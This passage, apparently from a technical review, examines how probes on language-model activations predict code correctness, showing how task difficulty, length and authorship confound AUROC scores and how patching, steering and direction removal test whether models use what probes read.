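| Easy task | Hard task | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | Ranked correctly |
| Easy task | Easy task | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | Tie |
| Hard task | Hard task | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | Tie |
| Hard task | Easy task | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | Ranked wrongly |

A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 0.81 + 0.18/2 = 0.90.

The usual precautions don't catch a probe that detects task difficulty instead of correctness. Keeping all attempts at a task on one side of the split stops the probe from memorising tasks, but signs of difficulty, such as a long specification, recur in new tasks. Shuffling the labels lowers the AUROC to 0.5, as it would for any real pattern. Comparing attempts at the same task does expose the problem, because the probe gives them all the same score. Every comparison is then a tie, and the AUROC within a task is exactly 0.5.

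Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the ordinary, pooled score as a weighted average:

AUROC(pooled) = λ · AUROC(within tasks) + (1 − λ) · AUROC(between tasks)

Here λ is the share of pass–fail pairs in which both attempts are at the same task. It is zero with one attempt per task and stays tiny even with repeated attempts. If the model in the example makes ten attempts at each of 100 tasks, it passes 500 times and fails 500 times, which gives 250,000 pairs. Each task contributes 9 × 1 = 9 same-task pairs, so λ is 900/250,000, or 0.0036. Improving the ranking within tasks from guessing to perfect would add only 0.0018 to the pooled score through that term.

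Bulut measured the two parts on mathematics problems, using a public collection of 256 attempts at each of 128 problems. A probe that read the model's activations after only four tokens of its answer had a pooled AUROC of 0.849. On the 22 problems with enough passes and failures to compare, its AUROC within a problem averaged 0.496. Ranking each attempt by how often the other attempts at its problem succeeded, without using the attempt itself, gave a pooled AUROC of 0.981.

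Probes can still find some information about individual attempts. When Bulut trained one to separate attempts at the same problem, it reached 0.556 after 32 tokens. Most of the signal came from three problems, and in two of them the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones. These results may not carry over to code, but the same arithmetic applies there.

### Predicting a pass before the code exists

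In *Code Correctness Signals in LLM Hidden States*, Di Cicco (2026) probed a 4-billion-parameter model on 444 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. The probe read the last token of the prompt and predicted whether the model's first program would pass. Its AUROC was 0.931, compared with 0.754 for a classifier given only the prompt's length. A revised version of the paper, *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, lowered these figures to the 0.881 and 0.657 given earlier.

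The model computes this vector from the prompt alone. If it wrote ten programs for the same task, all ten would share the vector, and the probe would give them the same score even if five passed and five failed. The probe's AUROC within a task is therefore always 0.5. At best, it can estimate how often this model passes the task.

That estimate could draw on the wording of the problem, its topic, how familiar the model is with similar problems, or a partly formed plan for the solution. Only the last two would reveal much about the model. Di Cicco used only the first attempt at each task, so we can't use the data to separate the task's general difficulty from anything specific to the model's solution.

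Diffusion language models start with a fully masked output and fill it in over many steps, instead of writing from left to right. In *Probing Functional Correctness in Diffusion Language Models*, Chiu and Liu (2026) tested two of them on MBPP, a set of short Python problems. Before the models had filled in anything, probes predicted with an AUROC of 0.75–0.76 whether the finished program would pass. A probe on the prompt activations of a left-to-right model predicted diffusion-model outcomes equally well (0.76), and better than it predicted the left-to-right model's own outcomes (0.69). This suggests that the early signal is mostly a kind of difficulty that different models share, although the comparison isn't fully independent because one of the diffusion models was derived from the left-to-right model.

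For the other control, Chiu and Liu started five outputs for each prompt from different random seeds, scored them after the first step, and completed only the one with the highest score. This raised accuracy by 0.0%, though it should have helped if the score contained useful information about the individual output. They ran this test on JSON data rather than programs, and the five outputs may have differed very little after one step.

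The score on MBPP rose to 0.84–0.87 at later steps, when the activations also reflect the program itself. Matching passing and failing programs for length left the scores unchanged, so length doesn't explain the rise. A classifier given the program's length and a few formatting features reached only 0.67–0.68, but those features didn't include the program's vocabulary, so a bag-of-words classifier might have done better. Repeating the seed test at a late step would show whether the probe distinguishes between attempts at the same task there.

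### Subtracting a confound

Di Cicco removed the effect of prompt length with residualisation, the regression described earlier. Most of the probe's score remained, at 0.911 in the original version of the paper and 0.842 in the revised one.

The method removes only linear effects because it subtracts a straight-line prediction from each number in the vector. The table shows hypothetical values of two activations for prompts of four lengths.

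| Prompt length | Number A | A after subtraction | Number B | B after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 400 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 600 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 800 | 4 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

Number A rises steadily with length, so the subtraction removes it completely. Number B is high for medium lengths, and the best straight line through it is flat, so the subtraction only shifts it by its average. If the medium-length tasks were the ones that passed, a probe could still predict every label from the length information left in B.

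The more flexible classifiers that Di Cicco fitted to prompt length could have picked up a pattern like B. They did no better than the linear one, so non-linear effects of length probably don't explain the result.

Other signs of difficulty stay in the activations and are a bigger problem. LiveCodeBench rates its tasks as easy, medium or hard, so a classifier given that rating and the words of the problem would be a more demanding baseline. Residualisation can also remove something relevant that the model represents about the solution, if it happens to increase with length.

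In the original version, the first attempt passed on only 15.8% of the 444 tasks, or about 70. The reported interval of ±0.008 describes the average over 50 splits of the same 444 tasks, so it understates how much the score might change on a new set of tasks.

### A repair signal that disappeared

In a second experiment, Di Cicco asked whether activations show that a model is about to repair its own faulty program. The model received its failed program and the error output, and tried again. For each of 236 tasks, the measurement was the change in the last prompt token's vector between the first attempt and the second:

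δ = h(second attempt) − h(first attempt)

Subtracting two vectors for the same task removes much of what depends only on the task. The average change still differed between the 128 successful repairs and the 108 failed ones. The difference had a length of 9.76, compared with an average of 3.64 and a maximum of 6.58 when the labels were shuffled 1,000 times. Di Cicco also computed the difference separately on two halves of the data, and its direction was fairly stable.

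But the prompts for the second attempt differed in obvious ways. The failed program averaged 189 tokens when the repair succeeded and 291 when it didn't, and the types of error differed too. After Di Cicco residualised against the failed program's length, the prompt's growth and the error type, the difference shrank to 3.72, about what shuffled labels produce, and the direction was no longer stable.

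The paper concludes that the signal reflects the repair prompt, not a separate representation of repair. This seems the safer interpretation, although the regression can't show why short programs are easier to repair. The result also shows that a shuffled-label test rules out few alternative explanations, since the original signal had passed it by a wide margin.

### Coding agents and their future edits

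In their study of coding agents, Silva and colleagues used shuffled labels as their only control. They ran no baselines for task difficulty, step number or run length, any of which could explain part of the probe's AUROC of 0.83 in predicting whether the current code passes its tests.

Difficulty varies widely on SWE-bench Verified, one of the two benchmarks Silva and colleagues used, which has 500 tasks from real Python projects. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) analysed the runs of 19 other agents on it. Of the 500 tasks, 55 were solved by none of the agents, 29 by all of them, and 416 by only some. Silva and colleagues collected up to ten runs per task for each model, so they could calculate scores within each task from their existing data.

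Run length is a less predictable confound. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that an agent's failed runs tend to be longer than its successful ones, but when they compared runs on the same task, the successful runs tended to be longer. Those runs came from different agents, so the reversal may partly be because better agents tend to take more steps. A probe that detects run length could therefore help identify failed runs when tasks are pooled but mislead within a single task.

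Step number matters because of how Silva and colleagues assigned labels. They labelled each edit by running the tests, and every later token keeps that label until the next edit. Tokens before the first edit get the label of the original code. That code has the fault the agent is supposed to fix, so its label for "passes all its tests" should always be "no". Its labels for "fewer failing tests than at the start" and "breaks a test that used to pass" are "no" by definition.

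A probe could gain a lot by detecting only whether the agent has edited anything yet. Suppose half of the vectors come from before the first edit, and half of the rest come from code that passes. Two-thirds of the "no" vectors are then from before the first edit, and the probe ranks every "yes" vector above them. It ties on the other third, so its AUROC is

2/3 + (1/3 × 1/2) = 0.83

The shares are invented, so the exact match with the study's best score is a coincidence, but it shows how large this effect could be. Scoring only the vectors after the first edit would remove the effect. Agents also run tests as they work, and the results stay in their context, so a separate baseline should use the latest test output.

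For the better of the two models, correctness probes scored only 0.65–0.66 at layer 1, compared with 0.83 in the middle layers, so the identity of nearby tokens explains little of the result. On SWE-Bench-Pro, which includes several programming languages, parsing probes did almost as well at layer 1 (0.73–0.76) as at their best layer (0.74–0.78). When tested on the all-Python benchmark, they fell to about chance, perhaps because they mainly recognised languages whose code often failed to compile. However, probes trained on the Python benchmark didn't do much better there either.

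Silva and colleagues also trained probes to predict the label k steps ahead, and concluded that agents anticipate the outcome of edits up to about 25 steps before making them. The figures for correctness, for one of the models, were approximately:

| Steps ahead | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

A label k steps ahead often describes code that already exists. The median run had 52 steps and two edits. If the edits came at steps 20 and 40, a probe predicting the label five steps ahead would be predicting the label of the current code at 37 of the 47 possible steps, because the agent makes no edit in between. For a probe predicting ten steps ahead, the same would be true at 22 of 42 steps.

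The confounds could also explain the shape of the curve. Runs could last at most 100 steps, and the researchers left out the last 50 steps of each run, so all the vectors come from the first 50 steps of runs longer than 50 steps. Whether the agent has made an edit yet strongly predicts the current label but predicts later labels progressively less well, which would make the curve fall. Task difficulty doesn't change during a run, so it would keep the curve slightly above chance even 50 steps ahead.

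Real anticipation that fades with distance could produce the same curve. A clearer test would use only steps where the next edit changes the label, and compare runs on the same task at the same step. Until then, the study is good evidence that activations somewhat predict future outcomes, but weak evidence that the model represents code it hasn't written yet.

### Correct and faulty programs for the same task

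Another way to control for difficulty is to compare a correct and a faulty program for the same task. In *Do LLMs Trust the Code They Write?*, Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025) gave a model each task twice, once with each program, and subtracted one last-token vector from the other, which cancels anything the task adds equally to both. They found the direction along which these differences vary most, and used the labels to choose the layer and which end of the direction meant "correct". A new program's score is the dot product of its vector with this direction.

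The direction of greatest variation captures whatever differs most between the two sets of programs, which may not be correctness. Here, the correct program was always the benchmark's reference solution and the faulty ones came from other language models, so the pairs differ in authorship as well as correctness.

On BigCodeBench, choosing the program with the highest length-adjusted probability under the model selected the reference solution only 5–6% of the time, compared with 27.5% for random choice. Judging by the probabilities the four models assigned, the reference solutions were therefore unusual compared with programs written by other models. A direction that detected unusual code could do well without detecting faults.

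A second experiment removed the difference in authorship. Each model wrote ten programs for each task, and Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues used the same kind of direction to choose one of the ten. The table gives averages over the four models on BigCodeBench.

| Data used to find the direction | Picks the reference solution out of four programs | Picks a passing program out of the model's own ten |
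|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 53.0% | 3.5% |
| MBPP+ (beginner problems) | 35.8% | 5.2% |
| Tasks written by a language model | 24.5% | 5.5% |
| None (random choice) | 27.5% | 4.6% |

The direction found on BigCodeBench was the best at picking out reference solutions and the worst at picking a passing program from the model's own attempts, as we'd expect if it mainly recognised reference solutions. But the evidence isn't strong, because the tasks were so hard that few attempts passed. With 367 tasks, one percentage point is only about four tasks, and few of the differences in this experiment were statistically significant.

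On the easier HumanEval, directions found on HumanEval itself picked a passing program 56% of the time on average, and those found on the tasks written by a language model did so 60% of the time. Random choice picked a passing program 54% of the time, and choosing the most probable program did so 57% of the time. The directions may therefore carry some signal about correctness when authorship is held constant, but it is much smaller than it appeared in the first experiment. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues leave open whether the models represent the program's logic or more superficial patterns that correlate with correct code.

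### Vulnerable functions and their fixes

Security fixes provide more closely matched pairs, because a vulnerable function and its repaired version usually share most of their text. Wiryadi trained probes on pairs of Python functions covering four types of weakness, including SQL injection, in which an attacker's input becomes part of a database command. All functions from the same project went into either the training data or the test data.

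The dataset contains one vulnerable and one fixed version of each function, so a probe that detected only the function's purpose would score about 0.5, unlike the difficulty probe in the opening example. This makes the AUROC of 0.77–0.85 more informative than the same score would be for test results. But fixes for the same weakness often look alike. Repairing an SQL injection, for instance, often means replacing string formatting with a parameterised query, and a bag-of-words classifier could learn to recognise that change.

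Testing on other types of weakness limits this shortcut. The 61–67% success rate reported earlier comes from 147 real vulnerabilities that developers fixed by changing a single function. The lower bounds of the 95% confidence intervals were 53–59%, so the probes probably detect something, though not very reliably.

The probes may be detecting length. Many security fixes add a check or a function call, which makes the fixed version longer. For four of the five models, the probe's input was the maximum of each number in the residual stream over all the function's tokens. Extra tokens give each maximum more chances to be high, so a linear probe could use these values to estimate length. The accuracy of a rule that always calls the shorter function vulnerable would therefore be a better baseline than the 50% expected from guessing. It would also be better to test the probes on fixes that leave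 the length unchanged.

Wiryadi instead compared the probes with prompts that asked the same models whether the code was vulnerable. The models wrote the same answer for both versions in 72–97% of pairs, so their answers usually couldn't show which version was vulnerable. Comparing the probability of "yes" for the two versions worked better. After the models had reasoned step by step, this method was right in 45–58% of pairs. The probes did better for all five models, but the difference was statistically significant for only one. The probes had also been trained on many labelled pairs, while the prompts contained a few examples at most.

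Like the probes for variable roles, these probes may rank pairs better than they classify single examples. Someone reviewing new code has no corrected version to compare it with. Wiryadi describes finding a reliable threshold as the main step towards using the probes in practice.

### What pairing leaves in place

Each kind of pair removes some explanations and leaves others:

| Pair | What stays the same | What can still differ |
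|---|---|---|
| Two attempts by one model at one task | Task, difficulty, author | Length, approach, wording |
| Reference solution and another model's failed program | Task, difficulty | Author, style, length |
| A failed attempt and the attempt to repair it | Task, author | Error message, length of the code in the prompt |
| Vulnerable function and its fix | Purpose, project, most of the text | Length of the edit, added checks and calls |

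Comparing two attempts by the same model at the same task is the best control for difficulty and authorship, but the attempts can still differ in surface cues, so the test also needs a text baseline. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compared correct and incorrect answers to the same question, using only 48 tokens from each answer. The probe identified the correct answer in 71% of 237 pairs, while a TF-IDF classifier using only the words in those tokens identified it in 76%. The correct answer took longer to reach its conclusion in 78% of the pairs, so both classifiers may have been detecting signs of a slower, more careful answer.

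Researchers can also compare lines within a single program. Klassert (2026), in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, automatically repaired incorrect programs and labelled the lines that the repair changed. The probes, some of them non-linear, predicted whether a whole program was correct with an AUROC of up to 0.90. Predicting which lines were faulty was much harder when the data mixed correct and incorrect programs. When Klassert used only programs known to be wrong, the three lines that the probe ranked most suspicious included the fault in up to 81% of cases.

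Ranking lines within a program holds the task, the author and the program's length constant, but it doesn't control for where faults usually occur or what kinds of line usually contain them. In a 20-line program with one faulty line, three random guesses would find it 15% of the time, but a rule that favoured conditions and index calculations might do considerably better. Beating such a rule would be better evidence that the activations distinguish a faulty line from a correct line of the same kind.

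## Whether the model uses what the probe reads

Suppose a probe at the colon of `if a != b:` predicts whether line 5 runs, the flags are balanced, and the embedding and untrained-network baselines both score at chance. Training has then put the result of the comparison into the activations, but the model may never use it. When a prompt asks for the final value of `r`, attention heads at the answer position can copy both flags from lines 1 and 2, and a later layer can compare them again without using the result at the colon.

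Transformers are prone to such by-products because they apply the same weights at every token position, as Darade and Thorat (2026) point out in *Represented Is Not Computed*. If a feed-forward network compares two flags at the position where the answer requires it, it will tend to compare them at any other position where attention has brought both flags together.

Whether a by-product affects the output depends on what later components read. If a component reads the residual stream through a weight matrix W, then moving the activation a distance c along a direction u changes the component's input by c·Wu (ignoring the rescaling that comes first). If Wu is zero for every later component, this move can't change the output, however well a probe reads the label along u. Researchers test for an effect by changing the activation and observing the output.

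### Three interventions and their controls

The first intervention is activation patching. In the flag program, `r` starts at 0 and line 5 sets it to 9, so a patch at the colon would go as follows:

1. Run the model with both flags true, so that line 5 doesn't run, and save the colon's vector at one layer.
2. Run it with `a` true and `b` false, where the right answer is 9, and overwrite the colon's vector with the saved one.
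3. Check whether the answer moves from 9 towards 0.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes two uses of the method. Patching an activation from a run that shows some behaviour into one that doesn't tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching in the other direction tests whether it is necessary.

A patch replaces the whole vector, so this one also copies the value of `b`. A second donor, with `a` false and `b` true, controls for that. Both flags differ from the original run, but line 5 still runs. If later layers take only the comparison from the colon, the answer stays at 9. If they take `b` from the colon and `a` from line 1, they get two true flags and the answer becomes 0. An answer of 9 would rule out that later layers use a record of just one flag from the colon, but they could still be using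 a record of both flags instead of the comparison.

The second intervention, steering, adds a direction to the activation:

h′ = h + α‖h‖u

Here u is a vector of length 1, such as the probe's normalised weights, and α sets the strength. Any large push may change some answers, so the researcher needs to repeat the experiment with pushes of the same size in random directions. But pushes of the same size can disrupt the model by different amounts. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) instead compares directions at strengths that change the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

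Steering experiments should also count right answers that become wrong. Accuracy can't fall on a test set of only failures, so even harmful steering can look useful. The experiments should also test the random directions on the same examples as the probe direction. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) tested whether the probe direction flipped initially correct answers, but ran the random directions on 50 examples that included initially wrong ones, which makes the two flip rates harder to compare.

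The third intervention removes a direction:

h′ = h − (u · h)u

The probe along u now gives every example the same score. A new probe may still find the label along another direction, so the researcher repeats the step until no linear probe beats the base rate. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues used removal to test which linguistic properties BERT needs to predict words. A probe's accuracy on a property did not correlate with how much BERT depended on that property.

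Removing an equal number of random directions controls for general damage, but not for the loss of the input itself. In *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) trained a small transformer to compute the remainder of a² + b after division by 113. The task never requires b², yet a linear probe read b² with 100% accuracy, because each value of b has its own embedding and the probe can learn the square for each. Removing b² then lowered the model's accuracy, which wrongly suggested that the model used b², when the accuracy fell because erasing b² completely also erased b.

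This problem should be smaller for balanced computed labels, because no single token supplies them. It would still be sensible to check that the model can report `a` and `b` correctly after the researcher removes the comparison.

### Quotients that never reach the answer

Darade and Thorat's experiment shows how far a convincing set of probe results can be from the route a model uses. They trained transformers to find one digit of a number written in another base. The input gives a number N from 0 to 999, a base B from 2 to 30 and a digit position D, counting from 0 on the right. The answer is

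⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and "mod B" means the remainder after dividing by B. For N = 437, B = 8 and D = 1, the steps give 8, then 437/8 = 54.625, then 54, then 6. In base 8, 437 is 665, and its middle digit is indeed 6.

The main model had 10 layers and vectors of 384 numbers. Darade and Thorat trained three copies from different random weights. The copies got an average of 99.83% of answers exactly right on combinations of number and base that didn't occur in training.

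Linear probes decoded the result of every step of the formula. At the token for D, which came last in the test prompts, they explained all of the variance in B^D after the first layer (layer 0) and 96% of the variance in the two quotients, rounded and unrounded, after layer 2. At the position that produces the second digit of the answer, a probe explained 94% of the variance in the answer after the last layer. A regression on the raw values of N, B and D explained only 25% for B^D, 50% for the quotients and 33% for the answer.

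Probes read some quantities nearly as well from the untrained network as from the trained one. For the quotients at D, training closed at most 33% of the gap between the untrained score and a perfect one, compared with 98% for B^D. The quotients' score of 96% is therefore weaker evidence that the model learned to compute them than it first appears.

Darade and Thorat then blocked attention from the answer positions to the D token, in some layers at a time, and left everything else unchanged:

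| Layers blocked | Exact answers |
|---|---|
| None | 99.83% |
| 0 | 99.83% |
| 0–1 | 73.08% |
| 0–2 | 55.85% |
| 4–9 | 99.75% |
| 2–9 | 91.04% |
| 1–9 | 35.06% |
| All | 32.06% |

Layer 1 matters most, and its attention reads what layer 0 wrote. The later layers, where the quotients are most readable, matter much less. This doesn't settle whether the model uses what the probe reads, because probes could already read the quotients fairly well from early layers.

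Patching gives a clearer answer. For each prompt, Darade and Thorat chose three donor prompts, one differing from it only in N, one only in B and one only in D. At every layer, they replaced what the answer positions read from the D token with what those positions would have read in the donor's run.

The answer in the example above is 6. A donor with N = 300 has a quotient of 37, and 37 mod 8 is 5. If the answer positions read the quotient from the D token, the patched model should output 5. If they read only D from that token, the model should still output 6.

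| Donor differs in | Original answer | Donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| N | 100% | 0% |
| B | 100% | 0% |
| D | 0% | 99.84% |

The D token therefore gives the answer positions information about which digit is requested, but no information about N or B that affects the answer. A search for a small sufficient set of attention routes supported this. Keeping about 20% of the candidate routes, counted layer by layer, preserved 93.40% accuracy. In these reduced networks, N, B and D reached the answer positions by mostly separate paths and combined only there.

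Darade and Thorat found that the answer doesn't depend on the quotients at the D token. They don't claim that the model never computes the formula, since it might do so at the answer positions, which they didn't analyze in detail.

The training data may explain why. Darade and Thorat shuffled N, B and D into all six possible orders. In four of them D comes before N, B or both, so a left-to-right model can't compute the quotient at the D token. Fetching the three inputs separately works in every order. Programs can also define their variables in many orders, so a value that a probe reads at one line may be available there only in some programs.

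### Probe accuracy and grammatical behaviour

An easier approach is to check whether models with better probe scores also behave better. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, did this for English grammar with 32 models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three kinds of probe to recover the links between words in a sentence's grammatical tree. They measured behaviour with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of sentence pairs. A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one.

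Probe scores explained at most about 5% of the variation in overall accuracy between models, and none of the three relationships was statistically significant. The relationship was significant for only one of 13 areas of grammar, the agreement of words such as "herself" with the noun they refer to. Agarwal and colleagues distrust even that result, because a control probe trained only to recover how similar two words are regardless of context also predicted accuracy on one area of grammar.

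In four difficult sets, a single link, such as the one between subject and verb, seems to decide the answer. On three of these sets, finding the link and judging the pair correctly either both succeeded or both failed only 40–60% of the time for most models. If each succeeded half the time independently, their outcomes would match 50% of the time.

This is good evidence against using probe scores to rank models, but weaker evidence about any one model. All 32 models might rely on grammatical links and differ in accuracy for other reasons. Agarwal and colleagues ran no interventions.

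Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, compare three measurements on the same 48 sentences in English, Chinese and German. In "John told Mary to leave", Mary is the one leaving. In "John promised Mary to leave", it is John, so picking the nearest noun gives the wrong answer. Lu and colleagues measured how often a model answers correctly, how often its own output matrix favours the right name when they apply it directly to a layer's activations, and how often a linear probe finds the right name. The last two figures come from the best layer, and guessing gives 50%:

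| Model | Model's answers | Output matrix | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B Instruct | 51.0% | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B Instruct | 51.0% | 58.3% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-14B Instruct | 79.2% | 79.2% | 100% |

The same order held in all seven models when averaged over languages and tasks, but part of it comes from picking the best layer. Guessing on 48 items has a standard deviation of about seven points, so the best of dozens of layers can easily score two standard deviations above 50% by chance. The 62.5% is therefore weak evidence that the Llama model encodes the answer at all.

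The two strongest cases have problems too. In sentences like the one with "promised", a probe can infer the label from the verb alone. When Lu and colleagues tested the probes on such sentences with verbs absent from training, the probes on the six smaller models lost much of their accuracy, which suggests lexical leakage. Only the probe on the 14-billion-parameter model stayed accurate. On one task, that model had answered only 58.3% of these sentences correctly. But it got 94–96% right with forced-choice prompts, averaged over both orders of the options, which leaves little gap to explain. A third scoring method gave 50%. The study therefore shows why the three measurements should be kept separate, but it doesn't provide a clear example of a model that encodes the answer and fails to use it.

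Both studies concern natural language, so their figures don't transfer to code, but the distinction and the method of taking all three measurements on the same examples do. For a code version of the nearest-noun problem, a researcher could ask the model for a variable's value when the most recent assignment in the text sits in a branch that didn't run, then compare the model's answer, the output matrix and the probe on each program.

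### Type predictions that steering restores

*Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering* (Lucchetti and Guha, 2025) provides the best evidence that code models use a property of programs beyond their wording. Lucchetti and Guha asked five models to fill in missing type annotations in Python and TypeScript. For example, in `def is_palindrome(s: ___)`, the body of the function shows that `s` is a string.

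They started with real programs for which a model predicted the right type. They then renamed variables, renamed types or deleted other annotations until the prediction was wrong. None of these edits changes the right answer. For each layer, the steering vector is the average difference between activations on the original and edited programs, at the last token before the prediction:

v = average of [h(original) − h(edited)]

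Lucchetti and Guha added these vectors in five adjacent layers while the model processed edited programs that they had not used to compute the vectors. Each test set contained 100 programs that the model had got wrong, with no type occurring more than four times. In TypeScript, steering in the middle layers corrected 50–60% of the errors when all kinds of edit were allowed, and up to 80% when the edits only renamed types. Putting two worked examples in the prompt nearly always helped less than steering.

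The 2024 version of Lucchetti and Guha's paper gives figures for random vectors. These are for the smallest model, StarCoderBase-1B, on Python:

| Edit | Steering vector | Random vector |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed types | 90% | 10% |
| Deleted annotations | 48% | 20% |
| Renamed variables | 24% | 17% |
| All edits | 36% | 16% |

The effect is clearly larger than noise for renamed types but small for renamed variables. Vectors from TypeScript also worked on Python, correcting 85% of errors from renamed types and 27% of errors from all edits. A vector that only promoted Python's names for types would not transfer like this, because the two languages name many types differently.

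The same vector corrects errors for many different types, so it can't specify which type is right. That information must come from the edited program, and the vector seems to help the information reach the output. Lucchetti and Guha conclude that the models have a robust mechanism for predicting types, which the edits fail to trigger. A vector that simply made later layers process odd names more like ordinary ones might have much the same effect, although the model would still have to infer the type from the rest of the code.

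The test sets contain only errors, so they can't show whether the steering vector damages correct predictions. Steering also worked less well when the model's wrong answer was vague but valid, such as `dict` instead of `Config`. The steering vector also isn't a probe's direction for any particular type. TypeProbe read types from the marker that prompts a model to fill a gap, which is also where Lucchetti and Guha steer their fill-in models. Patching that marker's vector between two programs that differ only in the right type would connect the two results more directly.

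In *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026) used steering to shift three code models substantially towards a chosen programming language or library, often even when the prompt specified the opposite. But a program's language is visible in its tokens, so this is little evidence about computed labels.

### When an intervention has no effect

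Several interventions on code models have failed, including steering towards variable roles and patching the links between tool calls. A failure is hard to interpret because the researcher may have changed the wrong thing.

A good direction for reading a label may be a poor direction for changing it. Suppose one number in the activation is the label plus some noise, and another is the same noise alone. The best probe subtracts the second from the first to cancel the noise, but the two classes differ only in the first number. Steering along the probe's weights raises the first number and lowers the second. Ordinary inputs never produce this combination, and only part of the change is to the number that contains the label.

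Sadeghi and Becker found this mismatch when they tested directions ranging from a noise-cancelling probe to the plain difference between class averages, for truthfulness and sentiment in three language models. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference in averages than the best direction for probing was. But a better direction may not be enough. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* tried seven ways of choosing a direction for correctness, including the difference in averages, and none consistently improved the answers.

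*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar failure for the carry in arithmetic. The researchers moved each activation along the probe's direction to the average value for the opposite carry. This favoured the answer matching that carry no more than moves of the same size along random perpendicular directions did. They conclude that the direction isn't sufficient to control the answer, but they don't conclude that the model ignores the carry.

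The layer where a probe does best may also be the wrong one to intervene on. Lu and colleagues steered Qwen3-0.6B Instruct along the probe's direction at that layer and changed none of the 32 answers they tried to change. They also patched in activations from other sentences, and subtracted the success rate for donor sentences that the model had answered wrongly. Patching helped most at or near the probe's best layer in two base models, but about ten layers later in two instruction-tuned models.

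Redundancy can also hide a real effect. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component that responds if either of two inputs is present. Disabling one input changes nothing because the other is enough, even if the model normally uses both. Some attention heads also take over when a researcher disables another head, and one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite found that this made up for about 70% of the loss. In code, removing the value of `x` at one line may have no effect if a later layer can work it out again from the assignments in the text.

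The result of a steering test can depend on how many components the researcher searches. *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs* (Kumar, Maity and colleagues, 2026) tested whether steering could make code models switch from Python to Rust, C# or PHP. When the researchers searched among 12 components for ones to steer, a token from the target language did not become the most likely next token in any of the 15 combinations of model and language. When they searched among 40, it did in six. An earlier version of the study had used only 12 and concluded that steering didn't work.

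A failed intervention is more informative when the same method can change the output when applied at the same place. In the lookup task with nouns and actions, steering towards the true answer worked far more reliably in some models than in others, so a null result would tell us more in those models. Darade and Thorat's experiment meets this standard. Patching from donors with a different N or B never changed the answer, but the same patch from donors with a different D changed it every time.
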